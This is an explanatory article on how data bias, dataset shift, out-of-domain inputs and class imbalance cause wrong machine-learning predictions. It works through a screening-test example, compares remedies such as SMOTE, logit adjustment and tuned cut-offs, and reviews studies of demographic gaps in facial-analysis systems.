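# Data bias, dataset shift and out-of-domain inputs as causes of wrong AI predictions

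## What are the three data-related causes of wrong predictions?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers collect examples of a task with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely match those answers. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and email providers use them to filter spam.

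A model can make wrong predictions because of problems with its data, even when its code has no bugs. The examples its developers collected may misrepresent the population they stand for, which is data bias. Conditions in use may differ from those in the examples, often because something changed after the examples were collected, which is dataset shift. Or the model may receive an out-of-domain input, a case outside the range for which its developers built and trained it. *Towards Risk-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) includes all three among the data-level risks of AI. Each one undermines a different part of the usual process for building and checking a model.

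### How developers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "sick" or "healthy". Each training example pairs an input x, such as a blood value or the pixels of a photograph, with a label y, which is the right answer. A person or a later observation, such as a biopsy, supplies the label.

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible answer and predict the most probable one. The probability of that answer is the model's confidence. To train the model, developers also need a measure of how bad an output is, called the loss. One common choice, the log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The log loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

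Training is a search for the version of the model, f, with the smallest average loss L over all n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The software usually searches in small steps. It computes how the average loss would change if each internal number moved slightly, moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A large model can memorise its training examples, so a low average loss on them is little evidence by itself that the model will predict well on new ones. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and use them only at the end, as a held-out test set. Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 held-out examples wrong. The standard error of that figure is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or just under one percentage point, so the true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%.

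That calculation depends on where the examples come from. A distribution gives the probability of each combination of input x and right answer y. The training distribution, P_train(x, y), describes the data used to train the model, and the deployment distribution, P_deploy(x, y), describes the cases the model is used on. The standard procedure assumes that training examples, test examples and future cases are all drawn independently from one distribution, so that P_train and P_deploy are the same. If they are, the test score is a fair estimate of performance in use.

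If they are not, the interval of 8% to 12% is just as narrow but is centred on the wrong error rate. It accounts only for the chance variation in drawing 1,000 examples from P_train. Ten thousand more test examples from the same source would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the error rate in deployment. Training does not check the assumption either, because it only minimises an average over the examples it is given. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that performance can drop significantly after deployment when real-world data differ from the training data.

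Support and calibration help describe how far a model's output can be trusted. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have non-zero probability under it, and a model has no training examples outside the support of its training distribution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives many patients a 70% probability of illness, roughly 70% of them will be ill. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the data distribution, so a model that is well calibrated on the held-out test set may not be well calibrated in use.

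### A screening test as a worked example

These quantities are easy to compute in an invented example. A screening test gives each patient one score, x. Healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and sick patients' scores follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The developers train a model on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, and the model only has to find a cut-off above which it labels a patient as sick.

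At any cut-off, a test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate, equal numbers of sick and healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
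| 1.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 26.1% |

The best cut-off is x = 1, halfway between the means, where the two bell curves cross. Any given score below that point is more common among the healthy, and any given score above it is more common among the sick. With enough training patients, minimising the average loss leads to this value.

The model's probabilities follow from the same two curves. The logarithm of the ratio between the "sick" curve and the "healthy" curve at a score x works out to 2x − 2. With equal numbers in each group, this gives

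P(sick given x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 2))

The probability is exactly 50% at the cut-off, 88.1% at a score of 2 and 98.2% at a score of 3. These figures are perfectly calibrated for the training distribution, so 88.1% of the patients in it who score 2 are sick.

Even so, the test misclassifies 15.9% of patients. Some healthy people score above 1 and some sick people score below it, and more data or better software cannot tell them apart by this score alone. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't prove that the data was bad. The three causes add errors to those the task makes unavoidable, or move errors from one group of patients to another.

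### Where each cause enters

Data bias enters at the first step, when developers collect the examples. Suppose they recruit their sick patients from a hospital ward for advanced cases, whose scores average 3, while the sick people who will later come for screening average 2. Training places the cut-off at 1.5, which is right for the patients in the sample. The held-out patients come from the same ward, so the test set has the same bias, and the developers measure a sensitivity and a specificity of 93.3% each. In real screening, the specificity is still 93.3%, but the sensitivity is only 69.1%. The model misses almost a third of the sick, compared with 15.9% for a model trained on representative patients, even though its test results were better than that model's. Unbalanced classes and wrong labels are other forms of data bias.

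Dataset shift can occur even when the examples were collected faultlessly. The developers sample the right patients, find the cut-off of 1, and correctly measure sensitivity and specificity at 84.1% each. Then the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads every score half a point higher, so healthy patients now average 0.5 and sick patients 2.5. Sensitivity rises to 93.3%, specificity drops to 69.1%, and the share of healthy people who get a false alarm nearly doubles, from 15.9% to 30.9%. The original test results were correct, but they are no longer a reliable guide to performance. This shift is easy to correct once somebody knows about it, because raising the cut-off to 1.5 brings both figures back to 84.1%. Other shifts are harder to correct, and the formal kinds of shift differ mainly in which part of the distribution changes.

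An out-of-domain input can cause a wrong prediction even when the training data are sound and most new patients resemble those in the data. Suppose a contaminated sample produces a score of 8. The formula above returns a probability of illness greater than 99.9999%, although only about one in a billion sick patients in the training distribution scores higher than 8. The score is technically within the support, because a normal curve never quite reaches zero, but any real training set has no examples in that region. The average loss therefore contains no term for such cases, so training does not make the output there sensible, and a test set drawn from the same patients does not reveal the problem.

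An out-of-domain input doesn't have to look unusual. A patient with a third condition that the test's designers never considered might score 1.4. The model would label this patient as sick with 69% confidence, which is an ordinary output, even though neither of its two possible answers is correct.

A developer would have to examine something different to find each cause. For data bias, they would examine how the sample was collected, and the error is present from the first day of use. For dataset shift, they would compare recent cases, ideally with labels, with older ones. For out-of-domain inputs, they would examine individual cases, because a model can be accurate on average while failing on every such input if these inputs are rare enough. A biased sample also makes P_train differ from P_deploy, so it formally counts as dataset shift too. This overlap makes it harder to trace a particular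 error to one cause.

### The place of these causes in wider lists of AI risks

Zhang and colleagues divide the risks of AI systems into two levels. They place data bias, dataset shift, out-of-domain data and adversarial attacks at the data level, and model bias, misspecification and uncertainty at the model level. Adversarial attacks are the deliberate case, in which someone alters an input or the training data to make the model fail.

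The screening test shows why the division into levels is useful. Misspecification, in its usual statistical sense, means that the model's form cannot express the true relationship. If the disease greatly raised some patients' scores and greatly lowered others', no single cut-off would work, however good the sample. Uncertainty includes, among other things, the 15.9% of errors that come from the overlap between the two curves. Better data would not fix either problem. Other papers divide the risks differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, lists "non-stationary distributions" and "noise and outliers" separately among eight risks.

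The largest attempt to combine such lists is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sorts 777 risks from 43 published documents into seven domains and 23 subdomains. One of those documents, the article by Zhang and colleagues, covers 3 subdomains, each in a different domain, while the median document covers 7. The article's list is narrow for this literature, much of which also deals with misuse, employment or the concentration of power.

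Slattery and colleagues cite the article in their account of systems that lack capability or robustness. They describe four situations in which a system fails to do its job:

- it lacks the skill that the task requires;
- it meets data or conditions that nobody anticipated during training;
- it cannot cope with unusual disturbances in the input, such as noise or an attacker's changes;
- its designers made an error or overlooked a bug.

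They cite six documents, including the article by Zhang and colleagues, for the second situation, which they label "out of distribution". Their wording covers both data and conditions, so it would include both a contaminated sample and a new analyser. That may be good enough for someone who wants a list of harms, but it is too coarse for someone who has to repair the screening test, because a new analyser requires a new cut-off, while the model should give no answer for a contaminated sample.

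*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database, puts data bias in another part of the scheme, listing biased training data as a source of unequal performance across groups, within the domain of discrimination and toxicity. The database sorts risks by the resulting harm, whereas Zhang and colleagues sort them by where the error enters. In the 2024 version of the database, lack of capability or robustness was the most common subdomain, with 9% of the risks and a mention in 59% of the documents. Unequal performance across groups accounted for 2% of the risks and appeared in 20% of the documents. These percentages measure how much the documents cover each subdomain. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is, so the figures don't show which cause produces more wrong predictions.

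The March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents and has a 24th subdomain for interactions among several AI systems. It also records when each risk arises. Sixty-nine of the documents present at least one risk that arises after deployment, and the article by Zhang and colleagues is one of the five that do not. Slattery and colleagues coded its risks either as arising before deployment or as "other", a category for risks with no clear time of occurrence, including those that can arise at both stages. The screening example illustrates both codes. The choice of hospital ward introduces the error before anyone uses the test, even though it affects patients only afterwards. A mismatch between training and use can exist on the day of release or develop years later.

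## How does class imbalance distort a classifier?

Class imbalance is a large difference in how often the possible answers occur in the training data. The developers of the screening test trained it on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, but most diseases are rare among the people who come for screening. In a random sample of those people, perhaps one in a hundred would be sick. A model trained on that sample would miss about nine out of ten sick patients, even though the sample would be representative.

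### How a rare class moves the cut-off

Assume for now that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, so the developers want as few errors as possible. The model should then label a score x as sick whenever the sick people with that score outnumber the healthy people with it. This depends on how common the score is within each group and on how large each group is. As before, the logarithm of the ratio between the "sick" curve and the "healthy" curve is 2x − 2. The sick therefore outnumber the healthy when

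2x − 2 > ln(P(healthy) / P(sick))

Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

x = 1 + 0.5 × ln(P(healthy) / P(sick))

When the two groups are the same size, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 1. When 10% of people are sick, the cut-off rises to 2.10 and the test finds 46% of the sick people. At a prevalence of 1%, the cut-off is 3.30 and the test finds 9.7% of them. At 0.1%, the cut-off is 4.45 and the share found drops to 0.7%.

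Training has worked correctly in all these cases. Very few healthy people score 3, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so most people with that score are still healthy. The model correctly gives a patient with this score a 36% probability of illness, then labels the patient healthy because 36% is less than half.

### What accuracy hides

The table shows the results at different cut-offs when 100,000 people are screened and 1,000 of them are sick. Precision is the share of flagged people who are sick. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

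| Cut-off | Sick people found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 15,707 | 84.1% | 5.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 2,252 | 97.2% | 18.2% | 73.9% |
| 3.30 | 97 | 48 | 99.05% | 67% | 54.8% |
| None (nobody flagged) | 0 | 0 | 99.00% | undefined | 50.0% |

Healthy people make up 99% of the cases, so accuracy mostly measures how well the test does on them. The most accurate cut-off scores only 0.05 percentage points higher than a rule that flags nobody. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while a rule that always gave the more common answer reached 97.68%.

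Balanced accuracy shows the problem because each class counts for half of the score, however rare it is. Recall, also called sensitivity, shows it too, but a test could reach 100% recall by flagging everybody. Researchers therefore often report recall with precision, or combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Another common measure, the G-mean, is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity.

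The best cut-off depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy and the G-mean are highest at a cut-off of 1, where 19 out of 20 alarms are false. Of the three cut-offs in the table, 2 has the best F1 score, at 0.27, compared with 0.10 at a cut-off of 1 and 0.17 at 3.30. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case found.

The area under the ROC curve, or ROC-AUC, avoids this choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the screening test it is 92.1% at every cut-off and every prevalence. ROC-AUC can show whether a remedy makes a model better at telling the classes apart or only moves its cut-off. It doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. For that, researchers can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1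 or 0). A lower score is better.

### Three problems under one name

People who complain about class imbalance may mean that different errors are given the wrong relative weight, that the rare class has too few examples, or that the class frequencies in training differ from those in use.

**A missed illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up**, so a hospital would rarely want the cut-off of 3.30, even though it gives the fewest errors. If one missed case does as much harm as k false alarms, the least harmful rule flags everyone whose probability of illness exceeds 1 / (1 + k). For k = 10 this is about 9%, which corresponds to a cut-off of 2.15. The total harm per 100,000 people is then equivalent to about 7,200 false alarms, compared with 9,100 at a cut-off of 3.30 and 17,300 at a cut-off of 1. The cut-off of 1 does worst here because it would be right only if a missed case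 were as bad as 99 false alarms.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that the problem is judging models by accuracy and always using a 50% probability threshold, not imbalance itself. They say doctors should choose the threshold based on the consequences of treatment, and the model only has to supply reliable probabilities.

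**There are too few rare examples.** The size of this problem depends on the number of rare examples rather than their share. With 10 sick patients in a sample of 1,000, the standard error of their average score is 1/√10, or 0.32, so the model could easily misplace the "sick" curve by a third of a point. With the same prevalence, a sample of a million people contains 10,000 sick patients, and the standard error drops to 0.01. Under-represented groups of people have the same problem, even when the classes are balanced.

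In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) show the combined effect of scarce examples and unequally serious errors. They gave a model only 25 labelled examples. When the minority class made up 10% of these, or two to three examples, the model missed about 80% of minority cases at the usual 50% cut-off. Moving the cut-off reduced the misses, but the ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was also much lower than with equal classes.

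**The class frequencies in training differ from those in use.** Many remedies for imbalance create this mismatch on purpose. A model trained on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients gives a patient with a score of 2 an 88.1% probability of illness. If only 1% of people are sick, the correct probability is 6.9%. Precision also drops, from 84.1% on a balanced test set to 5.1% in real screening. This is a form of label shift, and developers who know the real frequencies can correct the probabilities with a formula.

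### What happens inside a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new values from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With the log loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope.

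Suppose 1% of patients are sick, and a two-class network starts by giving every patient a 50% probability of illness. Each healthy patient then pushes the "sick" logit down by an amount proportional to 0.5, and each sick patient pushes it up by the same amount. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so the network quickly lowers its probability of illness for everyone. The pushes balance once the average probability reaches 1%, because 99 healthy patients then push down with 0.01 each and one sick patient pushes up with 0.99. After that, the network can improve only by learning to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

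Progress can be slow for the rare class because the software usually computes each training step from a small random batch of examples, and 72% of batches of 32 patients would contain no sick patient.

Imbalance can cause a further problem when there are many classes. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified mathematical version of a network after very long training. They proved that with balanced classes, the last layer gives each class its own direction, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible (120 degrees for three classes). With unbalanced classes, the directions of the rare classes draw together until the network can no longer tell them apart. They called this "minority collapse" and, after deriving it from the simplified model, confirmed it in experiments with real networks.

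### Remedies and how they work

To **move the cut-off**, developers train the model as usual on the original data and then flag everyone above a chosen probability. They can derive this probability from the costs, or try several on a validation set (examples set aside for choosing settings) and keep the best. McDowell and colleagues show that a probability equal to the minority class's share of the data mimics the effect of training on equal classes. In the 1% example, flagging everyone with a probability above 1% moves the cut-off on the score from 3.30 back to 1.

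With **cost weights**, the developers can multiply the loss of every sick patient by 99. The two classes then have equal weight in the average loss, and the model behaves as if half of all patients were sick. The cut-off moves to 1, but the probabilities also change, so the model again outputs 88.1% for a score of 2.

**Resampling** changes the training data to reduce the imbalance. From a sample with 1,000 sick and 99,000 healthy patients, random undersampling keeps all the sick patients and discards 98,000 healthy ones, which loses information about the healthy class. Random oversampling keeps everyone and repeats sick patients until the groups are equal. The repeated cases add no new information, and a flexible model may memorise them.

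**SMOTE**, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed, creates new minority examples instead of copies. It works as follows:

1. Take a minority example xᵢ and find its nearest neighbours within the minority class, usually five.
2. Pick one of these neighbours, xⱼ, at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add the new example xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with the minority label.

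If two sick patients score 2.0 and 2.6 and λ is 0.25, the synthetic patient scores 2.15. Every new point lies between two old ones, so the synthetic examples vary less than real ones would. According to theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, the distribution of synthetic examples generally doesn't match that of the minority class and thins out near its edges. Intharah and colleagues also counted 34,416 works that cite the SMOTE paper, half of them from outside computer science.

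**Logit adjustment**, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects the output of a network with many classes. The adjusted logit for class y is

f_y(x) − τ × ln(π_y)

Here f_y(x) is the original logit, π_y is the share of class y in the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the correction from Bayes' rule. The probability of class y given x is proportional to π_y times the probability of x given y, so a trained logit contains the term ln(π_y). Subtracting this term leaves a score that treats all classes as equally frequent, which minimises the average per-class error rate.

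Developers can also build the correction into training by adding τ × ln(π_y) to the logits inside the loss and leaving it out at prediction. Both versions appear in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), a competition entry. The competition's data had 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest. With τ = 1, the adjustment raises the logit of the rarest species by 7.2 relative to that of the most common. In the screening example, it raises the "sick" logit by 4.6 relative to the "healthy" one, which again moves the cut-off from 3.30 to 1.

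The formula assumes that the examples within each class look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, because a handful of training images can't represent all the variety that appears in use. Another weakness is that the class frequencies a network learns may differ from those in its training labels. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the learned frequencies from the network's average predictions. This raised the accuracy of existing methods on two large image datasets by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

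Applying two corrections for class imbalance at once can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports experiments on an image dataset with 100 classes, the largest with 100 times as many examples as the smallest. With balanced resampling alone, accuracy was 45.8% overall and 18.2% on the rarest classes. With logit adjustment alone, the figures were 47.2% and 26.1%. Using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell to 48.7%, from more than 62% with either method alone, and overall accuracy fell to 45.0%.

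### Does rebalancing help a model tell the classes apart?

With unlimited data, all of these remedies at full strength would set the screening test's cut-off at 1. Retraining on rebalanced data is therefore worthwhile only if it also improves the ranking of cases, or if nobody can change the cut-off.

Early comparisons favoured rebalancing. In a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe, the rebalancing method SMOTE raised a decision tree's average ROC-AUC across 104 datasets from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark didn't include the strongest methods for tabular data, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

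Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested seven classifiers, including the gradient-boosting methods LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, with five kinds of oversampling on 73 datasets. They repeated every experiment seven times with new random splits. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a small neural network from 0.673 to 0.804 and that of a decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost averaged 0.889 without any balancing, the best result of all, and 0.887 with SMOTE.

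They also compared SMOTE with a cut-off that they tuned on validation data. These are the average F1 scores for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Original data, cut-off at 50% | SMOTE, cut-off at 50% | Original data, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

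For the two strong classifiers, SMOTE and a tuned cut-off gave almost the same large gain. SMOTE was clearly better only for the weak neural network. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend tuning the cut-off because it requires training the model only once. They still advise oversampling when users must use a weak classifier or a fixed cut-off. For strong classifiers with a fixed cut-off, they found simple duplication as good as SMOTE.

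Part of the earlier enthusiasm came from how researchers choose settings. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor followed the common practice of picking the settings that did best on the test data, SMOTE and its variants appeared to help every classifier. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies and found that in 35 of them, researchers had used the evaluation data to choose settings. They also estimate that in 37% of applied studies, researchers resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which puts synthetic points made from test examples into the training data. One review they cite found more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply when the data was split correctly.

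Their own benchmark compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets and six classifiers, or 636 dataset-classifier pairs. SMOTE won 83.5% of the pairs by G-mean, 61.8% by F1 and 49.7% by ROC-AUC, so its benefit depended almost entirely on the measure. A model trained on balanced data has a cut-off near the one that maximises the G-mean, as in the screening example, so rebalancing can raise the G-mean even when the ranking stays the same. With two strong classifiers, tuning the cut-off on the original data beat SMOTE even by G-mean, with median differences of about 0.04.

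*Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for handling imbalance. It compares more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. On the 34 datasets with two classes, plain XGBoost averaged an F1 score of 60.9 out of 100. Methods that changed the loss or the weights averaged 68.4, and the best method, which trains a series of models on undersampled data, reached 73.9. Resampling before training averaged 60.8, no better than plain XGBoost. On datasets with more than two classes, plain XGBoost scored 74.6 and the best method, SMOTE, scored 75.8.

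These gains are large, but Liu and Luo didn't include a tuned cut-off in their comparison. In Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiments, tuning the cut-off alone raised the F1 score of XGBoost from 0.436 to 0.515. Some of the advantage of changed losses and weights could therefore come from a better cut-off, but the benchmark doesn't show how much.

Oversampling has also done badly with TabPFN, a newer neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a whole table of labelled examples as input and predicts new cases without further training, so users can't apply cost weights. McDowell and colleagues tested version 2.5 on 11 datasets with minority shares of 5% to 30%. Balanced accuracy averaged 71.0% without correction, 79.3% with a moved cut-off and 77.9% with undersampling. Duplicating minority examples lowered it to 62.1%, and adding synthetic examples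 from a generative model lowered it to 69.1%. Duplication did badly even though the test sets had equal classes, which favours any method that acts as if the classes were equal. When Intharah and colleagues tested version 3.5, SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and made the probabilities worse.

### What rebalancing does to probabilities

Resampling can make a model's probabilities unusable even when it leaves the ranking of cases intact. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries. 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained two versions of logistic regression, a simple model that outputs probabilities, on 2,695 of the women and tested them on the other 674. The inputs were the patient's age, the diameter of the tumour and the number of small growths on its inner surface. They trained each version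 once on the original data and once each after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE.

The ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. At a cut-off of 50%, the models without correction found only about 30% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing the data, or just lowering the cut-off to 19.2% (the share of malignant tumours in the training data), raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to roughly 76%.

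Rebalancing did, however, make the predicted probabilities too high. The calibration intercept measures how much a model's log-odds are too low on average, so a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. It was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. This is almost exactly the shift expected in theory. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one, so equalising the classes multiplies the odds of malignancy by 4.2, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. A woman with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 51%. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, acting on the rebalanced models would have been worse than treating nobody, after weighing unnecessary treatments against the cancers found.

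Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 situations, repeating each 2,000 times. When the outcome's frequency was 1%, the lowest they tested, rebalancing never improved the median ROC-AUC, and undersampling often reduced it.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, checked whether this holds for other models and diseases. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The three kinds of resampling lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. When the task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, undersampling left the ROC-AUC of XGBoost at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% probability for every participant would have given a Brier score of 0.038.

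In one exception, undersampling raised the ROC-AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, although the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, and partial balancing might do less damage. Recalibration may also help, but it could not always correct the probabilities in simulations that Intharah and colleagues cite.

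### Why weights fade in deep networks

Cost weights can also fail in large neural networks because their effect can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough training the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those without weights.

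This happens because a large network can often classify every training example correctly and push every loss towards zero. Multiplying a near-zero loss by 99 has little effect, so the weights hardly influence where the final boundary between the classes lies. In the screening example, by contrast, healthy and sick scores overlap, so some patients always have a substantial loss and their weights continue to matter. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, replied with a formal analysis of why the weights lose influence in networks that can separate their training data.

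Byrd and Lipton found that stopping training early or adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values in the network, preserves some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't. This makes the weights awkward to use, because their actual strength depends on settings that developers choose for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments, including some on small photographs with unequal class sizes, and got consistent results.

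Developers of image classifiers avoid much of this difficulty by rebalancing in a second stage of training. They first train the whole network on the natural class frequencies, then retrain only the last layer on balanced samples. In the work that Intharah and colleagues review, this gave better results than rebalancing from the start, which suggests that the earlier layers can learn useful features from unbalanced data. It didn't fully solve the calibration problem, because even after the second stage, networks that had learned from unbalanced data were more overconfident than those that had learned from balanced data.

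## How do unrepresentative samples and wrong labels cause errors?

A training set can contain each class in the right proportion and still misrepresent the world. It may include too few people from some group, or only people whom somebody decided to test. Its labels may record something other than what the developers want to predict. It may contain coincidences, such as a background that appears in most photographs of one kind of bird. Counting the examples in each class can reveal class imbalance, but not these problems.

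Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a model from data collection to daily use and distinguish seven sources of harm:

- historical bias: the data are accurate, but they reflect a state of the world that does harm if a model reproduces it;
- representation bias: the sample contains too little of some part of the population;
- measurement bias: the recorded features or labels are poor stand-ins for the quantity of interest, or poorer ones for some groups;
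- aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different rules;
- learning bias: choices made in training, such as the loss, widen the gaps between groups;
- evaluation bias: the test data do not represent the people on whom the model will be used;
- deployment bias: people use the model for a task other than the one it was built for.

Under-representing groups and collecting data selectively are forms of representation bias, and using a label that measures the wrong quantity is measurement bias. Coincidental features have no separate category, but they usually come from how the sample was assembled.

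### How an average conceals a failing group

Suppose a model is right in 96% of cases from a group that makes up 95% of the test set, and in 56% of cases from the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 56% = 94%

With two possible answers, 56% is little better than tossing a coin, yet the average is only two points below the majority's score. A developer who looked only at the average would adopt an update that raised the majority's score to 97% and lowered the minority's to 40%, because the average would rise slightly, to 94.15%.

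Reporting accuracy separately for each group solves this only if the test set is large enough. In a test set of 1,000 cases, about 50 come from the small group, so the standard error of its 56% accuracy is seven percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

Training has the same weakness because it also minimises an average. Suppose 5% of patients in the screening test belong to a group whose scores are all one point lower, so its healthy members average −1 and its sick members average 1. The best cut-off for this group is 0, but if half of each group is sick, training on the mixed sample moves the shared cut-off only from 1 to 0.96. The test then finds 85% of the sick people in the large group and 51% in the small one.

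### Gaps between groups in face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports 2017 tests of three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one standard test set, IJB-A, and 7.4% in another, Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The table gives the error rates.

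| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The mix of people in a test set strongly affects the overall error rate, a problem called evaluation bias. If the test set had IJB-A's mix of people and IBM's error rate in each group stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12.1%.

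Poor photographs could have caused part of the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

The study is strong evidence of a gap but weaker evidence of its cause. One plausible explanation is that the training data had too few darker-skinned women, but nobody outside the companies could check this because none of them said what data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that skin colour itself may matter less than facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data.

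More recent British tests concern a different task, matching a face against images of known people. They show that large gaps still occur, though not whether the three programs improved. The National Physical Laboratory published a test of the algorithm used to search the Police National Database on 5 December 2025, according to APCC (2025), the association of police and crime commissioners. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that still return a match. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower accuracy setting, this rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

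The Home Office said it had bought a new facial recognition algorithm with no statistically significant bias, but police were still using the old one when inspectors reviewed their searches in 2026, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. British forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and the inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

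*Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, disputes the claim that systems now used in Britain are less accurate on non-white faces. It cites the laboratory's finding that the database search returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. But that figure measures how often the search finds the right person, and a system can do this very well while producing far more false matches for one group than for another.

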